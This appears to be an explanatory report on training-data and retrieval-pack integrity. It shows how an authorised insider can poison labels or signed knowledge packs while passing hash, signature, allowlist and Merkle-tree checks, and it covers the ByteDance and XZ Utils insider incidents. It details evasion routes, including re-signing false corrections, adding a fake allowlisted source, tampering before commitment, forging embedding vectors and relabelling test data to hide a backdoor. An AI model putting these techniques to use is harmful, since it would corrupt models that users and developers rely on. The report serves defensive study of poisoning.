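# Limits of integrity assurance when an authorised insider can alter both training data and its provenance records

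## What signed manifests and allowlists prove, and what an insider can rewrite

Training-data integrity in AI security concerns whether a model learned from the data its developers intended. A model gets its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. The attacker may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose and that ordinary testing can easily miss.

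Developers protect training data largely by keeping records of it and checking the data against them. They compute a hash, or fingerprint, of each file, sign the list of hashes, restrict which sources the training pipeline will accept, and log who changed what. Most of these measures are now official advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashes, signatures and a signed ledger of changes.

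Signed manifests and allowlists work well against somebody who can reach the data but not the records, but much less well against an authorised insider, meaning a person or AI agent whose legitimate permissions include changing the data or the records. An insider who can change both can make false data match false records, so every comparison between them will succeed.

### Four labelled records

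Suppose a developer wants a classifier that sorts photographs of wild mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The training set has four records, each a photograph and its label.

| Record | Photograph | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Field mushroom | edible | University herbarium |
| 2 | Death cap | poisonous | University herbarium |
| 3 | Chanterelle | edible | Field-guide publisher |
| 4 | Destroying angel | poisonous | Field-guide publisher |

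The source in the last column is stored separately from the record itself, in a provenance record that describes where data came from, who handled them and how they changed. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page in its AI security guide, uses a similar definition from IBM.

The developer first computes a hash of each record, h1 to h4. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The functions in the US federal standard produce hashes of 160 to 512 bits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same hash. If somebody relabels record 2 as edible, h2 will almost certainly change. Dang (2012), in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, says hashes are used to detect whether a message has changed since its hash was generated. They don't reveal errors that were already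 there, such as a wrong label on a photograph.

Next the developer writes a manifest, a list of the four files with their hashes and sources. An attacker who can overwrite a photograph can probably overwrite the manifest too, so the developer signs it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Software hashes the manifest and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. It does not show whether the information was true when it was signed.

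A list is enough for four records, but with hundreds of millions the developer may want a Merkle root, a single hash that commits to every record through a tree of hashes. For the four records, the developer hashes h1 with h2 to get h12, h3 with h4 to get h34, and h12 with h34 to get the root. A change to record 2 changes h2, then h12, then the root. The tree also allows short proofs that a record is in the tree (inclusion proofs) or that a longer log extends an earlier one (consistency proofs).

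The last component is an allowlist, a list of the sources, files or signing keys the pipeline will accept. This one contains two sources, the herbarium and the publisher, and one signing key.

Before a training run, the pipeline verifies the manifest's signature and checks that the signing key and each source are on the allowlist. It then recomputes the hashes and the root and compares them with the manifest. If any check fails, training stops. The NSA similarly calls for checking a signed database's certificate when the run starts and, if the check fails, aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

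### Three changes to the dataset

Suppose an outsider breaks into the storage server and changes the death cap's label from poisonous to edible. The recomputed h2 no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the run stops. If the outsider also edits the manifest to list the new h2, the signature is no longer valid. Signing the altered manifest with another key fails too, because that key is not on the allowlist.

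Hashes can protect against a weakness the NSA describes in large image datasets that consist mostly of links. Some of the linked domains expire, and anyone who buys them can replace the images. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the curator attached hashes when compiling the list, whoever downloads the images can detect and discard the replacements.

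Suppose a data engineer on the team makes the same edit. The engineer's job includes correcting labels and issuing a new manifest after a correction. The engineer relabels the death cap as edible, recomputes h2, h12 and the root, writes "label corrected after review" in the provenance record, and signs the new manifest with the team's key. The signature verifies, the key is on the allowlist and the hashes agree, so training goes ahead on data that teach the model to classify death caps as edible.

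The engineer could also leave the four records alone and add a false source to the allowlist. Suppose the engineer sets up a website called the Northern Fungus Archive, fills it with photographs of death caps labelled edible, and adds it to the allowlist as a third approved source. The pipeline collects the photographs, hashes them and signs the enlarged manifest as usual. The check finds no mismatch because nobody has altered a file since it was collected, and it does not test whether the sources on the allowlist are genuine.

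Signatures can still help trace a change made by an insider. NIST notes that the recipient of signed data can use the signature to show someone else who produced it, and the NSA advises that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision. An investigator who later finds the false label can therefore learn whose key signed it if the engineer used a personal key, but only which team signed it if the whole team shares one. In both cases, someone has to become suspicious first. The NSA says signatures help to "prevent tampering by third parties", which does not cover an engineer authorised to change the data.

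### Why the check must treat both histories alike

None of this depends on weak cryptography. A perfect hash function and an unforgeable signature would give the same results.

A check's only input is the files, the manifest, the signature, the allowlist and the provenance record, and it either accepts or rejects them. If the photograph in record 2 is ambiguous, two different histories can produce the same input. In one, the specimen was an edible lookalike that somebody had mislabelled, and an honest engineer corrected the label and completed the paperwork. In the other, the specimen was a death cap and the original label was right, but an insider made the same change and completed the same paperwork. Because the check receives identical input in both cases, it must accept both or reject both.

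Randomising the check C does not help. If C rejects some changes at random, it rejects the false correction as often as the honest one, so a 5% chance of detection comes with a 5% rate of false alarms. Requiring more paperwork does not help either, if the insider can write it. If every correction must carry an annotator's name, a ticket number and a reason, the insider can make them up in a few minutes.

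The argument fails if v contains even one item that the insider cannot write and that would have been different in the honest history. Both conditions must hold. The insider may be unable to alter an outside notary's timestamp, but if it shows only that a manifest existed on Tuesday, and an honest engineer would also have filed one on Tuesday, it does not help distinguish the two histories.

The same condition applies to the signed, append-only ledger of data changes that the NSA recommends, partly so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". An engineer who can only append to the ledger cannot erase the death cap's old label, which helps an investigator. But the engineer can append a false correction without breaking the ledger's rules. Someone who administers the ledger and holds its keys may be able to rebuild it from the beginning.

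### Looking at the content

A partial exception is that someone can look at the photograph. If it plainly shows a death cap, a mycologist will object to the label "edible" however good the paperwork is. The mycologist relies on knowledge of mushrooms, which the insider cannot alter, and judges that an honest engineer would hardly ever have produced such a record. RAND repeats a forensic firm's list of ways to validate a document, which includes hashes, signatures, certificates and content analysis. Of these four, only content analysis bears on whether the document is true.

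An inspector who rejects records that look odd will reject some honest ones, because honest datasets also contain odd records. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane) notes that statistical detectors of poisoning produce both false positives and false negatives, and gives this as one reason for proposing VAMP, a system of signed manifests, instead. When poisoned records are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If 10 records in a million are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the clean records, reviewers will receive about 10,000 false alarms and 9 real ones.

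An insider can also plant poisoned records that look ordinary, such as one of a young death cap that resembles an edible species. The NSA concedes that subtle edits are harder to defend against when they look valid to human reviewers but still affect what a machine learns. An insider with access to the detector can test records on it before planting them.

### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

Accountants dealt with this problem long before machine learning existed, and an influential computer security model borrows from them. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that security research had favoured secrecy, the defence establishment's main concern, over the correctness of data. The paper led to a workshop that October, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) published the results in *Report of the Invitational Workshop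 on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, along with the original paper and further comments by Clark and Wilson.

The model separates constrained data items, which the system must keep correct, from unconstrained ones such as raw input. Users may change constrained items only through approved programs, called "transformation procedures". Each user has permission to run particular programs on particular data, and every run is recorded in an append-only log. A separate "integrity verification procedure" periodically checks whether the data are valid. By induction, if the data start out valid and every approved program turns valid data into valid data, the data remain valid after any number of runs.

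In the mushroom example, the labels are constrained items, the relabelling tool is a transformation procedure, and the pipeline's check before training is half of a verification procedure. Wilson's working group used the example of a storeroom, where one part of the verification balances the inventory records against each other and the other counts what is in the bins. Clark and Wilson wrote that the procedure is a serious cross-check only if it covers both the internal consistency of the data and their agreement with external reality. They admitted that their paper had not discussed this, and that counting stock is hard to fit into a formal model of a computer. The pipeline compares four records with a manifest, which corresponds to balancing the inventory records, but nobody has checked the labels against the specimens in the herbarium.

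The working group also noticed that the scope of a check depends on where one draws its boundary. A test of a keypunch operator checks whether the operator typed what was on the sheet, not whether the sheet was right. A signed manifest has a similarly narrow scope, covering only what happens after signing.

Clark and Wilson rely mainly on separation of duty to keep a system's data in agreement with the outside world. Different people perform different parts of an action, which prevents one person from making the system "internally consistent but divergent from the real world". In a purchasing department, separate people request the goods, write the order, receive the delivery and authorise the payment, so faking a delivery requires the cooperation of whoever receives the goods. In accounting, the worker with access to the assets does not also have access to their records. The data engineer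 who can both edit labels and sign manifests has access to both the data and the records that vouch for it.

The workshop considered separation of duties weak when two people repeat the same step, such as typing in the same form, and much stronger when they reach the same result by independent processes. Clark and Wilson also favoured dividing a task so that the participants have conflicting motives, which makes collusion less likely. Having a second engineer read the correction note and agree with it is close to the weak form, while having a mycologist label the photograph without seeing anyone else's label is closer to the strong form.

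The participants recorded many doubts about the model. A computer cannot tell whether two accounts belong to the same person, so registering a user must also require two people. The auditing group considered the log's integrity the foundation of the model and wanted the log to have the highest protection. The assurance group doubted that the inductive argument was sound for anything except toy systems. Clark and Wilson themselves thought the model might be most effective only where data can be checked against an external reality. A weather forecast, for example, cannot be checked until the day arrives. Some training data can be checked against reality, such as a label saying whether a mushroom is edible. There is no such check for a rater's opinion that one chatbot answer is better than another, and the nearest substitute is to ask more raters.

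### How far write access can extend

What an insider can get away with depends on which parts of the system the insider can write.

- Data only. The insider can relabel the death cap but cannot sign a manifest. This is the outsider's position, and the hash check catches the change.
- Records only. The insider cannot touch the photographs but can attribute them falsely. Moving record 3 from the publisher to the herbarium changes no photograph and none of h1 to h4, so a freshly signed manifest will pass. The allowlist is also a record, and an insider who can edit it can get the pipeline to bring in new data, as with the false archive.
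- Both data and records. The insider can make the false correction and sign for it. The log still shows that somebody changed record 2, and when, to anyone who reads it.
- Both, plus the log. The insider can remove or rewrite the log entry as well. The remaining evidence is whatever copies other people happen to have kept, and the specimen in the herbarium.
- Both, plus the approver. Where a change needs a second person's consent, the insider may control that person's account, have that person's cooperation, or count on an approval without a reading. The log stays intact and shows an orderly change with two names on it.

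These extents of access do not always build on one another, since an insider may control the approver but not the log. Job titles can also mislead. For example, a storage administrator may be able to write to the data, the records and the log without having any role in labelling.

The available remedies all try to put something beyond the insider's reach, but none of them checks the data against the real world. Outside anchoring deposits a hash of the data or records, at a known time, with a party the insider cannot control. A signature alone does not prove when something was signed because, as Stokes and colleagues note, the signer may have set the local clock dishonestly. Multi-party approval requires two or more people to authorise a change before it takes effect, sometimes through a threshold signature that no single key-holder can produce. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware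 or software about which code ran on which inputs. It may come from a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a computation from the machine's operator.

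## Falsified vehicle labels and a proposed Merkle-tree defence

*Poisoned Acoustics*, a preprint from February 2026, describes an attack on real data that is much like the mislabelled death cap. The researchers trained a model to recognise vehicles by sound, changed a few dozen labels, and proposed a signed Merkle tree as the remedy. Their threat model includes a malicious insider, so the remedy should be judged by how well it works against one.

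The recordings come from *MELAUDIS* (2024), a collection of Melbourne traffic sounds that Parineh compiled, covering six vehicle types. The researchers used about 9,600 clips across the six types. They converted each clip into a log-mel spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency band is over time, and trained a small convolutional neural network on the images.

The attack changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car" without altering the audio. The trained model then misclassified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set. Its overall accuracy was not detectably different from the unpoisoned model's 87.6%.

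### How much the 48 labels did

The attacker relabelled about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data. The preprint gives the size of the attack as 0.5% of the dataset, which makes it seem smaller than it was.

The share of a class that is relabelled may be the more useful number. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a similar attack on a classifier that separates network attacks from ordinary traffic. Relabelling 5% or 10% of its 1,134 attack examples as harmless had no measurable effect, but at 15% the model missed 38.7% of attacks. The data and the model are very different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a few flipped labels matter most in a class with few examples. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, reports that at the same poisoning rate, backdoors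 took hold more easily in imbalanced datasets when the attacker relabelled rare classes as the common one.

The acoustic researchers also tried a backdoor, using a small patch on the spectrogram as the trigger. The model misclassified trucks as cars just as often without the patch as with it, so the trigger was redundant.

One of the preprint's tables lists an attack with 192 flipped labels, which cannot be right because the attack only relabels trucks and there were about 182 to flip. The figure was probably calculated as 2% of the whole dataset of 9,600 clips, without checking how many trucks were available. The figure of 48 flips is also exactly 0.5% of 9,600. If the attack applied that rate only to the training portion, the true number of flips would be somewhat lower, about 38 with an 80% training split. The main result would still hold after that correction. The row with 192 flips can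 at most describe a model that never saw a clip labelled "truck", and such a model would obviously fail on trucks.

A bigger question is how many trucks the model would have missed anyway. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) defines the "clean-label floor" as the attack success rate that ordinary error would produce in a model trained on honest labels. In its image experiments, the floor was 0.1% for trucks mistaken for deer and 6.1% for dogs mistaken for cats.

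An acoustic model could mistake most trucks for cars even without poisoning. Ashhad, Goenka and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring*, trained a small network on unpoisoned German traffic recordings. It reached 94% accuracy overall but recognised 22% of the trucks. Twenty human listeners did only a little better, calling 61% of the trucks cars. When the team balanced the classes in training, the network recognised 84% of the trucks but misclassified many more cars, so the baseline error rate for trucks depends heavily on how the model is trained. If the unpoisoned Melbourne model was as bad at recognising trucks as the unbalanced German one, the flipped labels raised the error rate from 78% to 95.7%. The attack would still have succeeded, but its effect would be much smaller than the 95.7% figure alone suggests.

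The evidence is also statistically weak. It comes from one small model trained from three random starting points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 95.7% runs from 88% to 100%. If the researchers held out a fifth of the clips for testing, they had about 46 test trucks, so each truck changes the result by more than two percentage points.

### Why overall accuracy hardly moves

The preprint's more lasting contribution is a bound on how much an attack of this kind can reduce accuracy. The bound doesn't depend on three seeds or on the number of trucks in Melbourne.

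Overall accuracy is a weighted average. For each class, take its recall, the share of its examples that the model gets right, and multiply it by the class's share of the test data. The sum over all classes is the accuracy. Let β be the trucks' share, r their recall before the attack and r′ their recall afterwards. If the attack leaves the other classes as they were, their terms cancel, and

loss of accuracy = β × (r − r′) ≤ β,

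because recall cannot be higher than 1 or lower than 0. Trucks make up about 3% of the data, so the loss is at most 3 percentage points. Even a model that got every single truck wrong would score at least 84.6%.

The bound applies only to targeted attacks. Flipping labels at random damages every class, which makes the attack noticeable. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits reduced one simple model's accuracy by 7 points, but a more robust model's by less than 1. Jagielski and Severi (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead targeted one subgroup of the data and described the attack as extremely stealthy, because the errors fall on ordinary inputs and need no trigger.

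The preprint also argues that monitoring overall accuracy is provably insufficient, because a 3-point drop in accuracy is smaller than the variation between training runs. That comparison alone does not prove the claim. The variation depends on the model and the test set, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. On a test set of about 1,900 clips, a 3-point drop is 58 extra mistakes, which a careful team might well notice.

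The formula makes the reported result slightly puzzling. A model that recognised every truck before the attack and 4.3% of them afterwards would have lost 2.9 points, but the researchers detected no loss. Perhaps variation between runs hid it, or the model got a little better at recognising cars. Or perhaps the model recognised few trucks even before the attack. If performance on the other classes did not change, the unpoisoned model must have been missing more than 60% of trucks for the loss to stay below 1 point.

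A developer can easily avoid the bound by checking recall for each class separately. With six classes, a fall in truck recall from 100% to 4.3% lowers the average recall by only 16 points. This check works against an outsider, or an insider who can write only to the training set. An insider who can also edit the test labels can find the truck clips that sound most like cars and label them as cars, so that the model's mistakes on those clips count as correct answers.

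### What the tree commits to

The proposed defence combines content addressing, which identifies each file by its hash, with a Merkle tree over the dataset and a digital signature. The signature scheme, ML-DSA-65, comes from a NIST standard designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Each leaf of the tree has to hash the clip together with its label. The 48 changes don't touch the audio, so a tree built over the sound files alone would have the same root before and after the attack.

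In a scheme like this, somebody signs the root when the dataset is ready, and the trainer later checks the files against it, as the mushroom pipeline did. How much trust the preprint's "trust-minimized" design removes depends on when the tampering happens. For example, the team might sign the root on a Monday and train on the Friday, and the same 48 changes could be made on different days.

If the insider changes the labels on Tuesday and does nothing else, the trainer detects the change because the rebuilt root differs from Monday's, and training stops. If the team kept Monday's leaf hashes as well as the root, it can also identify which 48 records changed.

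If the insider changes the labels on Sunday, before the Merkle tree is built on Monday, the trainer accepts them. The tree is built from the false labels, and there is no earlier root to compare it with, so every later check of those labels will succeed. The commitment even protects the false labels, because a colleague who quietly corrected one would trigger an alarm.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider could exploit the same gap. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles and copies them in a predictable order. Someone who vandalises an article just before it is copied gets the vandalism into the snapshot, where it stays even if a moderator reverts the article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way.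 One of their remedies is to hold a snapshot back while moderators review it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%. A team could similarly wait between labelling and signing, but this only helps if the reviewers are independent of the insider. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume, for their short-term defences, that nobody has poisoned the dataset's index through "insider risk or compromise".

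Committing earlier also helps to some extent. If the recording equipment hashed each clip as it came in, and the labelling tool hashed each label as the annotator entered it, Sunday's changes would not match the committed hashes. However, whoever enters the first label could still enter a false one.

In the remaining case, the insider changes the labels on Wednesday, rebuilds the tree and signs the new root. The signature is valid and the files match, so a trainer who receives only the latest root goes ahead, while one who kept Monday's root will see that it has changed. The attack's success therefore depends on whether someone outside the insider's control kept a copy of the old root. A public log could keep that copy, but neither the tree nor a quantum-resistant signature ensures that one is kept.

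Anyone who notices the second root must still work out why the data changed, because datasets often change for honest reasons. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a set of 3.3 million captioned images again after five years, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Re-encoding or resizing an image changes its hash. A new root in the acoustic dataset might likewise mean that somebody had trimmed the clips. The old root proves that something changed, but an investigator also needs the old leaf hashes or the old data to find the 48 labels.

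### Listening to the clips

An investigator who does find the altered records will see 48 trucks relabelled as cars, with a note saying that a reviewer had corrected them. The note is unusually plausible because most listeners in the German study also labelled such trucks as cars. Ashhad and colleagues found that 444 of their 511 truck recordings fell into a quiet group, which they attributed to trucks passing far from the microphone, and they considered those recordings too unreliable for training. An honest engineer cleaning up such a dataset would alter much the same records as an insider trying to stop the model from detecting trucks. Establishing whether the new labels were correct would take evidence from outside the audio, such as roadside video.

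Software can do some of the listening, and it may be the only practical check for changes made before the commitment. Image experiments by Dey and Islam give an idea of how well this works. They studied FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels of 1,500 out of 50,000 images. Their audit compares each image's label with the labels of the most similar images, so its accuracy depends on how the software judges similarity. When the audit used the internal features of a model trained on the poisoned labels, it ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than an unchanged one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 97% with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels. DINOv2 provided an independent basis for comparison because the attacker could write the labels but had no influence over the model.

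The audits were better at ranking labels than at removing the backdoor. Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious examples, retrained the model and measured the attack again. Their best audit eliminated the backdoor when the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer. About a quarter of the attack survived when the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, cats as dogs, or cars as trucks. They suggest that the difference depends on how many examples an attacker can relabel without making them stand out, though they tested only one pair of classes where that number was zero. Trucks and cars heard from the roadside are probably one of the harder pairs, since people confuse them too.

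An insider may also know how the audit works. When Dey and Islam gave a simulated attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code, the audit that had performed best against the ordinary attack was the first to fail. Deleting suspect data is also damaging when the class under attack is rare. In the test on trucks and deer, the audit discarded 6% of the training data. Discarding the same fraction of the Melbourne clips would remove 576 recordings, three times the number of trucks in the training set. Correctly labelled recordings of distant trucks would be among the most likely to be removed.

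## A poisoned knowledge pack with a valid signature

Developers also sign data that a model reads after training, when it is answering questions. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested a question-answering assistant on an offline Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages most similar to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The passages reach the device in a knowledge pack, a bundle of documents with a search index and a signed manifest of hashes.

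An insider may be able to write false passages for a knowledge pack and get them signed, so signatures have the same weakness here as in the mushroom example. Poisoning a pack is not data poisoning in the strict sense, though, because the pack doesn't change the model.

The device depends heavily on its publisher because it is slow to build packs itself. Preparing 950 passages for the search index took the Raspberry Pi almost 29 minutes, while verifying the signature and hashes of a finished pack took about 4 milliseconds. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore propose that publishers build and sign packs elsewhere and devices only verify them.

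### Authenticity, freshness and content

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis separate three layers of protection. The signed manifest shows that the pack comes from an authorised publisher (authenticity) and is unchanged (integrity).

Freshness means that nobody has replaced the current pack with an older one. A signature on a two-year-old pack still verifies even if the publisher has since withdrawn its advice, so the manifest also needs a version number and an expiry date. Content trust means that the passages are true and contain no planted instructions. Neither a signature nor a version number can establish this.

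The study borrows many of its freshness checks from software update systems. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for protecting such systems, covers authenticity and freshness in detail but treats the delivered files as "opaque to the framework", so it does not assess their contents.

### Nine attacks on an update

The device in the experiment held a trust store, a list of publisher keys that served as its allowlist. The list contained the publisher's current key and an earlier key marked as revoked.

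Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted a signature from any key in the trust store and checked the file hashes. The layered one also checked the version, expiry date, key revocation and compatibility with the device's embedding model, the software that turns text into vectors for searching. They tested both verifiers on nine invalid packs.

| Pack offered to the device | Basic verifier | Layered verifier | Reason for the layered verifier's rejection |
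|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Key not in the trust store |
| One passage modified | Rejected | Rejected | Hash mismatch |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | Hash mismatch |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected | Version not newer |
| Current pack issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Version not newer |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected | Past its expiry date |
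| Built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Incompatible model |
| Signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Key revoked |
| Signed with the revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected | Signature fails with the named key |

An earlier version of the layered verifier accepted the last attack in the table. That version checked the signature against every key in the trust store, then separately checked whether the key named in the manifest was revoked. An attacker with the revoked key could pass both checks by signing the manifest with it and naming the current key in the manifest. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, changed the verifier to test the signature only with the named key, and repeated all the tests. The perfect score is from the corrected version, and its designers wrote the list of attacks.

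The additional checks took only about 0.02 milliseconds, but they rely on several conditions the experiment did not test. For example, an attacker must not be able to reset the version number stored on the device or add a key to the trust store. TUF protects its own list of keys by requiring holders of both the old and the new keys to sign any replacement list.

Version numbers also can't reveal that somebody is withholding an update. TUF's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps presenting files that the client has already seen. As a defence, one of TUF's signed files has a short expiry date, and the publisher re-signs it frequently. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, this lets clients quickly detect that they are not receiving the latest version. A device without a network connection can't fetch a new copy every day, so someone must keep carrying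 replacements to it if its packs expire quickly. Longer expiry periods reduce that work but let an attacker withhold an update for longer.

*RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), an Internet Engineering Task Force document on firmware updates, describes a related attack on a device that has been offline for a long time. The attacker supplies an update that is newer than the installed version but older than the latest one, and the device treats it as current. The document suggests showing the user the expiry date for confirmation or, if the user is the attacker, confirming online, for example with a trusted timestamp server, which a disconnected device cannot contact.

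### The pack that both verifiers accepted

For the poisoning test, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that a 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly from the clean pack. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and asserted a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result with the publisher's current key.

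Both verifiers accepted the pack, as the researchers had expected, because it was newer, unexpired, compatible and properly signed. An insider at the publisher can choose the version number and expiry date, and so can pass the additional checks without access to the device's clock or stored version number.

The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and gave a different wrong answer to one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis count the refusals as damage too, because users lost answers they could get before.

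The version check can make recovery harder. Once a device has installed the poisoned pack, it will reject the older clean one, so the publisher has to reissue the clean passages with a higher version number.

### Checking an answer against false evidence

The assistant ran further checks after verification. One withheld the answer if the best passage's similarity to the question scored below 0.50. Honest passages averaged 0.60 for answerable questions, while the poisoned passages averaged 0.80 because they repeated the question. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed honest passages first.

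Two more checks compared the answer with the retrieved passages. A span check tested whether the answer's words appeared in one of them, and an entailment check used a small language model to estimate whether a passage implied the answer. The span check stopped one of the 14 planted answers, and the other 13 passed every check.

The entailment check was weak even on clean data. About a tenth of correct answers received an entailment probability below 0.001, so the researchers had to set the threshold close to zero to retain 90% of them. A stronger check would still have accepted the planted answers, because the poisoned passages implied them. Those answers received an average probability of 0.92, and a perfect entailment check would have scored them even higher.

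For example, one of the study's questions is about Warsaw's symbol, which is a mermaid. Suppose an insider adds passages in which the symbol is a lion, and the model answers "a lion". The check tests whether the passages support the answer, so it correctly finds that they do. If the model instead answered "a mermaid" from its training, the check would find no support and might reject the right answer.

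Comparing passages could help if some honest ones remained. In this experiment, poisoned passages took an average of 2.9 of the 3 places for each question, or about 87 of 90 overall, so the model and the later checks received no honest passage on nearly every question.

### What 30 questions can show

Whether the verifiers accept the pack doesn't depend on the number of questions, so one accepted pack is enough to demonstrate the gap. The sample of questions matters for estimating how much damage the poisoned passages do.

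The researchers tested only questions the model had already answered correctly, which can exaggerate a drop if some of those answers were lucky. Luck is unlikely to explain a drop from 30 to 0, because the model ran with its randomness turned off. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), a follow-up to the first study, also reproduced 60 of 60 earlier answers exactly.

The share of planted answers is less certain. The 14 successes in 30 questions give a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 64%, even if the questions are treated as a random sample. All 30 questions came from one Wikipedia-based set, and the test used one model on one device. The instruction to decline questions that the passages did not answer may also have affected how often the model refused.

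The Raspberry Pi experiment followed the method of *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which reported a much higher success rate. *PoisonedRAG* also inserted five passages per question, but into a collection of nearly 2.7 million. On one dataset, 97% of the targeted questions received the planted answer. The two experiments used different models and passages, so the gap doesn't show that the smaller system was safer. The earlier result suggests that poisoned passages need not be a large share of the collection, though they made up about 14% of the enlarged pack on the Raspberry Pi.

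The number of poisoned passages the software retrieves for a question may matter more. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis easily met that condition, with five poisoned passages available for three retrieval places. They did not test how few would have been enough, or whether the poisoned pack affected answers to other questions.

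### Vetting before signing

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher must establish that a pack's content can be trusted before signing it, by curating the passages, checking where they came from and testing the pack for attacks. Both work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area, but their experiment supports the conclusion that the device's checks are not enough. It does not show how well vetting would work. They acknowledge that a curator might spot their templated passages more easily than carefully optimised ones.

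Vetting also takes place at the publisher, where the insider works. Moran and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a manifest or its contents before signing can do everything the legitimate author can. If the insider replaces passages after review but before signing, the signature will cover text no reviewer has seen. The reviewer therefore has to be someone other than the insider, and the signer has to confirm that the files' hashes match those of the reviewed files.

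Reading the text is not enough either, because a pack usually includes a vector for each passage, which the search software uses to judge similarity. In the follow-up, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis considered an insider who ships harmless-looking text with vectors chosen so that the search returns it for unrelated questions. They added a note saying that the requested information was not available and tested it on 100 answerable questions. When the signature was the only check, the note reached the model on every question.

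The device can recompute the vectors from the text, but honest vectors may not match exactly because of small numerical differences. When the check allowed enough difference for a compressed embedding model, the note still reached the model on 94% of questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With a much stricter check, the note reached the model on 2% of questions. The device can avoid the problem by discarding the publisher's vectors and computing its own, which took about 73 seconds with a smaller embedding model than in the first study. This only ensures that the vectors match the text, and the text may still be false.

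Software was not much help in vetting the text. The researchers compared new passages with existing ones to detect edits that silently changed a fact. This detector scored 0.18 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, because it treated a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. A search for near-duplicates scored 0.998, but an attacker could defeat it by fully rewording the passage.

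Feretzakis and Papaspyridis put more trust in rules about who may change what. In the follow-up, someone with a content key can add passages, but replacing or deleting existing ones requires signatures from several editors. This rule and the other structural checks stopped all 12 structural attacks they tried. But every poisoned passage in the first experiment was an addition, so the insider would have needed only the content key to sign them under this rule.

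## Insider tampering at ByteDance and in XZ Utils

In the experiments described so far, researchers played the insider, but two incidents that came to light in 2024 involved real insiders. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with colleagues' training runs. A trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a free compression program, put a backdoor into releases and signed them with a genuine key.

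### What ByteDance confirmed

In October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that the company rejected many of the claims about the damage. One rumour held that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, and cost millions of dollars. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that ByteDance called this exaggerated and said its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected.

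An internal notice that November, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), was more specific. It accused the intern of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training jobs, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his own account on a podcast on 12 October 2026. He admitted stopping or freezing another intern's program about five times in ten days, using code GPT wrote for him. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their jobs. Former colleagues answered with a document alleging a much longer campaign against two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a column published four days after the podcast, compares the three accounts.

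| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
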